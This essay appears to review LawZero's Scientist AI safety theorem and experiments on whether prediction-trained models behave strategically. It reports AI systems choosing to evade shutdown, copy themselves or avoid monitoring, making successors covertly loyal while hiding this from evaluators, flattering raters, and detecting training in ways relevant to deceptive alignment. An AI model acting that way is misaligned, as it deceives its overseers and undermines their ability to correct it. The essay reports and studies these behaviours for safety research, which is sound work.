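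R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, with each predictor weighted by the probability that randomly setting a network's starting weights produces it. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a million and C_bad is at most 100, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds at every training step, so it still applies if a developer stops training early.

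The proof is short. Training leaves the network in some band, and the chance of danger in each band is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be larger. The difficult part is showing that the two factors are small. The full safety case assumes that:

- the training objective is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior;
- no training signal depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers;
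- nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events;
- training includes enough questions about harm;
- dangerous predictors are rare in every band;
- training does not concentrate on the dangerous ones;
- the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail.

A large enough C_bad nearly always exists, because no fraction can exceed 100%. If one predictor in a million is dangerous, a C_bad of a million satisfies the inequality, but the theorem's upper bound on the probability is then 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem is therefore useful only if C_bad is far smaller than 1/R_shell. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, because no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

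They also offer a simpler argument for readers who don't accept this. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This argument doesn't rely on C_bad, but it doesn't show that a network still some distance from the posterior is safe, and every real network will be some distance from it.

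### Ten harmful directions in ten thousand

An appendix to the paper works out how rare dangerous predictors would be in an idealised case. The posterior is the centre of a sphere, and the predictors with a certain loss are the points on its surface. The direction from the centre to a point represents that predictor's pattern of errors. The space has d dimensions, and only m of them matter for the harm. A predictor is dangerous only if v, the share of its squared error that lies in those m dimensions, reaches some threshold. The average value of v across these predictors is m/d.

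If the points are spread evenly over the sphere and the threshold is above m/d, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d

With 10,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to the harm, the harmful dimensions hold on average 0.001 of a predictor's error. If the threshold is 0.01, a dangerous predictor must have at least ten times that share. D is then about 0.01407, and multiplying it by 5,000 gives 70.3, so the dangerous fraction is at most e^−70.3, or about 3 in 10^31.

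Training could make dangerous predictors much more common than this and still leave them rare. If it multiplied the fraction by e^50, which is about 5 × 10^21, the bound would rise to about 1.5 in 10^9. But the result is very sensitive to the threshold:

| Share of error that makes a predictor dangerous | Bound before training | Bound if training multiplies it by e^50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 in 10^31 | 1.5 in 10^9 |
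| 0.005 | 1.6 in 10^9 | None |
| 0.002 | 14% | None |
| 0.001 or less | None | None |

At 0.001, the threshold equals the average, so an ordinary predictor has enough error in the harmful dimensions to be dangerous, and the formula gives no protection.

The more general version of the bound allows for three things that could use up the margin of 70.3 in the exponent. Training may accidentally favour dangerous predictors, the random starting weights may already favour them, and many different patterns of error may lead to the same harm. A thousand such patterns would use up 6.9 of the margin. Bengio and colleagues expect the effect of training to grow with the number of harmful dimensions rather than the far larger total number of dimensions. With 10 harmful dimensions, an effect of 50 would fit that expectation.

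### Whether real networks spread danger so thinly

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely to point in any direction, which may not be true of real networks. Suppose training nearly eliminated errors in 9,000 of the 10,000 dimensions and left the remaining error spread evenly over the other 1,000, including the 10 harmful ones. The average share of error in the harmful dimensions would rise to 10/1,000, or 0.01, which equals the threshold, so the bound of 3 in 10^31 would no longer hold.

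Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors line up with directions in which the weights can vary a lot with little change in the loss. They reply that errors in answers about harm should raise the loss, since training includes many questions about harm. This is a reasonable argument for expecting harmful errors to shrink during training, but it doesn't show how common they are among the networks that remain.

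Networks also tend to make related mistakes together. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users before severe harm occurred. If each misjudgment independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper includes this calculation only as an illustration. If the network had learned that flattery is harmless, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 misjudgments, which together might be about as likely as the mistake itself.

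Training should find and correct a broad mistake of that kind more easily than 10,000 separate ones. But the theorem holds only if such mistakes are rare in every band, including the bands a network passes through before anyone has corrected the mistakes.

Bengio uses the game of Go to argue that goal-serving behaviour rarely arises by chance. If only one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes about a hundred good moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10^−200. Yet a network trained only to predict strong players' moves learns to play far better than chance without being rewarded for winning, because those moves contain the information it needs. Training can therefore produce extremely rare, goal-serving behaviour without a training signal based on the goal, if the data come from people who pursued it.

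The Go case doesn't refute Bengio's argument, because his conclusion is about predictors that slant their own answers to gain power, and LawZero's data would present human strategies as things to explain, not as examples to follow. But the case does show that a behaviour's rarity among random networks is weak evidence about trained ones, as Belrose and Pope's reply to Carlsmith also suggests. LawZero needs evidence about any accidental connections between accuracy and dangerous behaviour, and so far it has mainly plausible arguments.

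### Manipulators in the posterior

The theorem is harder to apply to Christiano's problem, because the fault would lie in the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one, much as a history book can describe a tyrant. If such an agent were the best explanation of the data, auditors could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also forecast harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

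This reply works well for an ordinary schemer, such as a bank manager who hides losses. It is less convincing for the manipulators Christiano imagined, because they control what their hypothesis predicts. They would choose a low estimate of harm at the important moment, and might choose a reassuring explanation too. The theorem couldn't reveal this, because its definition of danger uses the posterior's own estimate of how likely the harm is, so a posterior that manipulators had corrupted could count as safe.

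LawZero's design may also help by requiring every future event to follow the same causal mechanism as some comparable past event. A hypothesis that described the world accurately for years and then departed from it would need a mechanism that included the exception, which would take longer to describe. That should reduce the hypothesis's weight, but nobody has calculated by how much, and the manipulators' program might still be shorter overall.

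### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. A criminal could still use an honest predictor, and an honest predictor could still be wrong because it had too little data or computing power. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, so it doesn't show what would happen if several interacted.

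It also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio described how to build such an agent, which would be a planner. For each possible action, the system estimates how likely it is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then uses the estimates to choose an action. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can make such an agent safe, but the 2026 paper leaves the proof to later work.

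A plain answer could also lead to a dangerous agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. A guardrail might catch the plan if the designers had listed the creation of such agents as a harmful event.

Knowledge that the network can't express in words is a more direct gap, because it could conceal a mesa-optimiser. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves this problem. They argue that a hidden optimiser would still have to distort many answers about harm to do damage, so it would be one of the rare dangerous predictors. This argument relies on the same assumption as before, that dangerous predictors are rare.

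### A predictor that models itself

Critics had already raised several of these doubts about the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues. Raymond Douglas, an AI safety researcher, objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. He gave the example of a network trained to classify chess moves by quality, which would become a chess player as soon as somebody played the moves it rated highest. He is right about the combined system, which has a goal in the game. But the classifier would give the same answers if nobody played them, so the example doesn't show that it behaves strategically towards its users.

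The 2025 paper described the Scientist AI as having no awareness of its own situation. Douglas's other, more fundamental objection was that a very capable predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. Douglas added that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever the predictor's model of the world failed to match reality, even if its predictions were accurate. For example, several models might fit all the data but make different predictions about the future, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

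The 2026 design effectively allows for self-modelling, since it requires the predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers, so the design's safety no longer depends on the predictor being ignorant of itself. The posterior also averages over world models in fixed proportions, leaving no choice between them. However, a real network only approximates that average, so some of the freedom Douglas described could remain.

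A reply to Douglas placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a system on a company's share price over several years, with many actions and constant feedback from the world. A competent system trained this way is almost certain to be a powerful agent. At the other end, developers score each output directly and ignore its effects, which does not select for powerful agents. Douglas agreed that LawZero's proposals push away from agency, but doubted that they would hold up at superhuman levels of ability.

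Another participant pointed out a possible drawback. If less agentic training is also less efficient, developers will need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing may bring back some of the agency they avoided. In an extreme case, a developer could pick weights at random until the loss happened to be low. That method doesn't reward consequences, but hardly anyone would consider it safer. Nobody has measured whether the net effect favours LawZero.

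The pseudonymous writer Lorxus objected that a predictor that ignores its own existence can only describe a world without it. In that world, nobody reads its forecasts, its chips are doing other work, and the scientists who built it have other jobs. But people want predictions about the world in which they have the answer. The 2026 paper answers most of this objection by treating each announcement as an intervention, so the predictions are about the real world.

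Lorxus also suggested that the system might send information to its later versions by affecting the world in ways that show up in the data for its next round of training. Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include the effects of earlier forecasts. Training doesn't reward the earlier predictor for these effects, and it keeps no memory between questions. But if developers ran many rounds and kept the designs that performed best in the world, they would be selecting designs for their consequences, over years instead of within a single training run.

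### The missing experiments

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of these claims on a trained Scientist AI predictor. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed none, but the page also omitted the 2026 safety paper, so the list was incomplete. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

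LawZero does list an experiment on ordinary language models, in which Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters while the models processed a chosen sentence. In some trials they blocked part of the signal, as a training technique called dropout does, and in others they added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

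Since developers use dropout only during training, a network might be able to recognise training by detecting dropout, even if the text gave no clue. Deceptive alignment requires an ability of this kind. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses the ability to behave differently, but it weakens the objection that a network couldn't detect when training had ended.

Bengio and colleagues propose tests of the theorem's assumptions. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts, group those with similar losses, and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the weight updates, helps identify the dangerous predictors in a group. If it did, training might favor them. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none could not prove it, because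 no one could sample enough predictors to measure a fraction as small as 3 in 10^31.

Early tests may also use a different kind of system from the final predictor. LawZero intends to train the final predictor from scratch on contextualised data, but suggests that experiments could retrain an existing language model, which would be much cheaper. According to the interview with Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. But a retrained language model might keep some behaviour from its earlier training, so a failure could come from that behaviour. Even a success would not test the theorem's assumptions about starting weights.

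## What models trained only to predict do

LawZero's predictor is still untested, but researchers have studied many other networks trained only to match recorded data, with no reward for anything that happened after they gave an answer. The narrowest learned a single board game, and the broadest are base language models, whose training text covers much of what people have put online. Broader data include more people pursuing plans, which makes it harder to tell whether a strategy in the output is the network's own or an imitation of those people.

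### A board game that nobody tried to win

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its only data were lists of squares in the order the players filled them, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules.

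A computer generated the 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. The network could not have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues left out of training every game that began on one of the four possible opening squares, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was only 0.02%.

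Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by using probes, which are small programs that read the state of each square from a network's internal signals. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. That alone doesn't show that the network used the information, so they altered the signals until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach.

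Othello-GPT's training did not reward winning. If the rules changed so that the player with fewer discs won, the random games it was trained on would stay the same, because their moves were not chosen to reach any particular result. The same training would then produce the same network, so nothing in the network can depend on which result counts as a win.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, whose players presumably did want to win. Reversing the rule would change those games and therefore the network's predictions. But training scored this version only on whether it predicted the player's move, even if that move was a blunder. The network learned some of the players' strategy as a pattern in the data, much as a Go network does when it learns from strong players' moves.

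### How well the hidden board holds up

Later studies strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that even a very simple probe could read the board if it labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

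Other studies found that these internal models can fail in unfamiliar positions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) interrupted Othello games with legal moves that the network would not have made. The network trained on random games carried on almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games contain little information about those positions. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

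A network that almost always predicts legal chess moves can still have large gaps in its model of the game. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games. Those with the most data predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then wrote an opponent that chose legal moves to lure the network into an illegal one. It succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on ten million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38% of games that began with familiar moves and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

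Balogh and Jelasity also found that probes could often read the board correctly even when the network predicted an illegal move. They concluded that in most of their networks, the board a probe extracts has no causal role in the prediction. This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, but the methods differ. Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network, while Balogh and Jelasity only measured how the probe and the predictions were related. Their chess probes also read only the network's last layer.

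Physics provides a clearer example of prediction without much understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that best described the network's answers were nonsense. One left out the distance, and the formula changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

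Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They took a network trained to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned as much about the board as predicting legal moves required.

These failures of knowledge don't suggest that any of the networks was strategic, but they are evidence against the idea that accurate prediction guarantees a good world model. LawZero's scaffold would query its predictor about what would follow announcements that nobody has ever made, and these networks did badly on unfamiliar questions of that sort. However, all of them were tiny by current standards, and a network trained on many kinds of data may be more likely to learn laws that hold everywhere.

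### Better weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long predicted the weather by calculating how the atmosphere should move under the laws of physics. Since July 2025 it has also run a neural network called AIFS ENS. Both systems produce about 50 forecasts for the same days, and the spread between them shows how uncertain the forecast is.

Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the network learned from records of the weather between 1979 and 2023. Training scored it with a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature:

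E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, E means the average, and lower scores are better. If a forecast gives equal chances to 14 and 18 degrees and the temperature is 14, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the score is 1. A forecast of exactly 16 degrees would score 2. Since y comes from an old record, the network's output can't change it, and training can't reward the network for influencing anything.

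Earlier networks learned by minimising squared error, and their weather maps came out too smooth. If a storm might hit either of two towns, forecasting moderate rain in both has a lower expected squared error than guessing one. This hedging came entirely from the scoring rule, not from a motive like a sports pundit's wish to protect a reputation, and a different rule largely removed it.

*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's networks typically make errors 5–15% smaller than the physics-based system's when forecasting several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. The networks are also better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, though worse at predicting how strong it will be. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports that a newer network did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570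 combinations of weather variable and forecast length, with an average improvement of 8.3%.

Forecasts of extreme weather can still be poor. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson found that both of ECMWF's ensembles forecast too little rain, and that the network's forecasts were further off, probably in part because its grid is coarser.

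A weather predictor can outperform the conventional method in daily use without having any goal concerning the weather. This is good evidence that people can build a non-strategic expert in one field, but it doesn't show much about general knowledge, because predicting the weather involves almost none of what makes the general case difficult.

A weather network's forecasts don't affect the weather, so it never has to choose between several forecasts that would each come true. Predicting a bank failure is different because the prediction can cause the failure. The network also doesn't have to model anyone's plans. Predicting the wind over a coastal town takes physics, while predicting whether the town will evacuate also requires knowing what the mayor wants and whether people trust the mayor. And since the network can output only weather, it can't use language to persuade anyone.

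Weather services also collected most of the evidence. They have measured the same quantities all over the world for decades, and ECMWF combines the measurements with its physics-based model to reconstruct past weather. The network learned from those reconstructions. No record of wars or financial crises is nearly as complete.

### Why text predictors produce schemers

Base language models have broad knowledge, which weather networks lack, but people with aims wrote their training text. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero hold that a model trained to match human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but will often behave like an agent because it imitates people, who are agents.

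GPT models don't seem to pursue any goal across everything they write, yet a suitable prompt makes them produce goal-directed behaviour. The pseudonymous researcher janus set out the simulator view of these models in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). On this view, a language model is like the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people without having the people's goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, similarly describes chatbots as playing a part.

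Training gives a network a reason to work out what a writer or character is after. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Knowing the persona makes the next words easier to predict. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) accordingly treats a base model as a mixture of personas. In its simplest form, such a mixture gives the next utterance u, after the text c, the probability

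P(u | c) = Σ P(h | c) × P(u | h, c)

where the sum runs over the possible personas h. Suppose a story introduces an engineer, and 5% of engineers in such stories are saboteurs. The engineer then deletes a log file, which 60% of the saboteurs would do but only 2% of the others. The probability that this engineer is a saboteur rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.019), or 61%, so most continuations will now involve more sabotage. The network could produce all of them without favouring sabotage in the least.

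### Whose strategy it is

A character can be strategic within a story, as David is when he gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. If the system can also send David's emails, then it is strategic as a whole.

The network is harder to test for strategic behavior. It has no separate setting for its own preferences, so nobody can change them without also changing its knowledge. Changing the world outside the story doesn't help either, because the network gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. An indirect test would check whether its predictions depart from what people would really have written, always in a direction that serves the same outcome outside the text. That pattern would be evidence that the network itself has a strategy.

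Ordinary training discourages a model from slanting its predictions toward outcomes it prefers, because slanted predictions match the text less well. With unlimited representative data and perfect training, a base model would match human text exactly, leaving no room for preferences of its own. Real networks make errors, especially on text unlike their training data, and those errors could allow an inner optimiser to survive.

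A character can have some influence even if the model isn't connected to email or anything else, because everything a language model writes becomes part of its input. Dumas, discussing the essay by Marks and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, repeats an anecdote from janus about stories written by base models. A character produces a "magic book" and says that whatever it contains will shape the rest of the story. The character then writes in the book, and the story follows what was written, since those words are now part of the text the model continues. This is only an anecdote, and the model may just have been predicting what magic books do in stories, but it still shows how a character's plan can steer a network that only predicts.

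### Base models and the temptation of power

Two studies from 2026 tested whether base models produce the behaviour that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from that text after the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

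Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it loyal to the assistant's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad option always had some advantage for an AI system with goals of its own. The artificial documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

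| Training text | Bad option chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad option chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text leaned only slightly towards the good option. Across the models, choices ranged from 9% to 51% depending on what they had read about AI, although none had ever been rewarded for gaining power or staying switched on. The simulator view predicts this dependence, because on that view a base model answers by estimating what an AI assistant would do. The choices look much less like those of a network that had learned on its own that power is useful, since learning that shouldn't depend so heavily on a few documents about AI.

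The bad examples had a weaker effect than the good ones. They raised the rate by six points on the situations they covered and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same further training as assistants, which reduced but did not eliminate the differences between them.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3 models write their own answers to 76 scenarios about topics such as evading shutdown, copying themselves and avoiding monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short addition that either stressed finishing the task without interruption or demanded openness and obedience to human overrides. Another language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-seeking strategy.

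| Model | Power-seeking answers when the prompt stressed finishing the task | Power-seeking answers when the prompt demanded obedience |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 72% | 4% |
| 30 billion parameters, base | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 82% | 3% |

The base models could write plans for evading shutdown, but one or two sentences in the prompt changed how often they did so by 35 to 42 percentage points. This again suggests that the prompt selects what kind of AI the text is about. The instruction-tuned models, which had learned to do as they were told, proposed such plans much more often than the base models when the prompt encouraged it and much less often when the prompt discouraged it. Since every prompt did one or the other, the experiment doesn't show how often a base model would propose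 such a plan under a neutral prompt.

Base models follow instructions unreliably, which would explain the remaining 24% or 25% more simply than a preference that the prompt failed to suppress. A demand for obedience at the start of a story doesn't guarantee that the characters will obey, and disobedience often makes a better story.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

Both experiments asked for a single answer, but a strategy may succeed only after many steps. Base models are poor at long tasks because nobody has trained them to stay on task. Even in Hoscilowicz's short scenarios, they were the only models that produced unusable answers, such as gibberish or endless repetition. A base model that fails to carry out a long scheme may therefore lack the ability rather than the goal. Developers can fix this weakness with further training, but the model is then no longer trained only to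 predict.

Base models are also hard to question. If a researcher asks one why it chose an option, it may continue with another question, as if it were completing an exam paper. Researchers can avoid this by writing the prompt as a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations before the real question. But an explanation obtained this way is what such an assistant would plausibly say, and does not necessarily describe what happened inside the network.

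The training text is a further problem because it includes decades of stories and research about scheming AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of a reply for Claude Opus 4, a model further trained as an assistant, about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues thought it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this particular goal.

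Training on descriptions alone can also change how a model behaves. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a language model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that even training on stories about human characters can pass those characters' traits to the assistant.

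Removing text about AI is only a partial solution. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 9% of their main training data, but the rest still described people who lie to keep their jobs and generals who seize power. Removing those descriptions too would take away much of what a model needs to know about the world.

The same ambiguity affects tests of finished AI assistants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies in which assistants had resisted shutdown or tried to preserve their preferences. It concluded that such dramatic scenarios can't yet show whether an assistant is preserving itself to achieve a goal or displaying simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario.

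More tests of the same kind might not be enough, because an agent's past behaviour often doesn't determine its choices in a new situation, even if observers know what it is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects a disease and blood pressure. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two internal models fit everything the AI has seen and done, but one favours the first treatment and the other the second.

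Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices, especially if the new situation resembles one that was common before. But a few hundred multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns don't much resemble a model's future work in a company or a ministry. Looking inside the network might reveal more, as it did with Othello-GPT. In that case, the researchers knew the rules of the game and could check the board state they found in the network against the real one, but nobody has a comparable way to check findings about a language model's goals.

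## What training on outcomes adds

Developers usually train a base model further with reinforcement learning before releasing it. If strategic behaviour comes with knowledge, a base model that knew enough would already have it, and the later training would only make it easier to see. If strategic behaviour comes from training a system on outcomes, two systems that know the same things could behave very differently.

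A new leading model has usually learned from more data than the last one and also had more reinforcement learning. If it behaves more strategically, comparing the two models can't show which change was responsible.

### Imitated goals and rewarded effects

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the behaviour of AI agents in several serious incidents in 2026 to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate what people have written. Those people were pursuing goals, so the patterns the model reproduces reflect those goals. For example, staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances are common themes in human writing.

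The second stage is reinforcement learning. Some of it rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, and some rewards completing tasks that involve using software tools or working with people. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, rewards responses that human raters approve of or that AI systems predict they would approve of. Bengio argues that reinforcement learning leads a network to compute the effects of its actions and select the ones that achieve a goal, and that the network keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming after training ends.

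Flattery shows how the stages differ. Suppose 30% of the advisers in the training text flatter their clients. A model that imitated the text perfectly would flatter 30% of the time, whether or not anybody liked it. Suppose also that raters approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. Training on approval makes flattery more common for as long as that difference lasts. With enough training, and nothing to counteract it, the model will flatter nearly everyone.

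Both stages can also lead to the same behaviour. Bengio notes that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. So an agent that resists replacement might be doing so to finish a task, but it might also be imitating a character from a novel, and a description of the incident isn't enough to tell which.

Bengio offers all this as hypotheses. He expects a larger model that trains for longer to be better at finding actions that work. On his account, knowing more about the world helps a system achieve a goal but doesn't give it one.

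The inference from "training rewarded this effect" to "the system selects its actions for this effect" needs the most evidence. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reinforcement learning shapes reasoning, points out that a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training task without representing reward. Similarly, a model might flatter out of habit. If it kept flattering after learning that its new raters hated flattery, its flattery would not be strategic.

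### Behaviour that was already there

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so its results depend on how the model behaved beforehand. Developers usually train a model to copy examples of good answers first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after this stage helps to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically in between.

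They could predict the changes better by also considering how well each behaviour scored. In the training method they describe, a model makes several attempts at each task, and the attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. With each batch of attempts, a behaviour's weight in the model changes by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If 1% of attempts flatter the user and score 1.5 above average, the weight rises by 0.015κη. If 20% do, it rises by 0.3κη, twenty times as much.

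The formula includes both of Bengio's causes. Imitation largely determines how often a model tries something at the start, and the scoring determines whether it tries it more often later. So finding a behaviour in a model before reinforcement learning doesn't show that the later training was harmless, because a tactic that appears in one answer in a hundred can become the usual one. A model that knows more tactics may also try more of them, which is one way knowledge can add to the effect of outcome training.

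### Measuring effort apart from ability

An agent that fails at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the estimated result of full effort. A model that is bad at a task can still get the top score of 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

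The tasks involve imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a single measurement is typically off by about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose separate tests show that a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. It has then gained 0.9 cm over random choice, out of the 1.8 cm its measuring ability allows, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

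In a second task, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible, which takes planning but no measuring. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines everything, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

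Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to use somewhat less than their full ability on tasks that required measuring. Models often stopped measuring too soon. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was only the first step in building a tower. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only a little.

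The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from how well the models performed. This supports treating goal-directedness and ability as separate properties, since a model can have a useful skill and not use it. But the user supplied the goal, so a high score shows that a model works diligently toward that goal and is only weak evidence about whether it has goals of its own.

The study also doesn't show what outcome training contributes. It included no base models for comparison. Everitt and colleagues also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made them hard to assess. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce such models, so the study largely missed the systems most relevant to this question.

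Later work has continued to control for ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had an agent pass ordinary skill tests before they varied its environment and goals. They then used probes to look for information about the goal in its internal signals. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals could distract it.

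### Four stages of one training run

A model that behaves well may be following its developers' intentions or its own predictions of what will score well. During training, both usually lead to the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that the company had saved at four points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

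The researchers gave two copies of a model different beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy on documents in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. They trained the other copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes its grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns a reward. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

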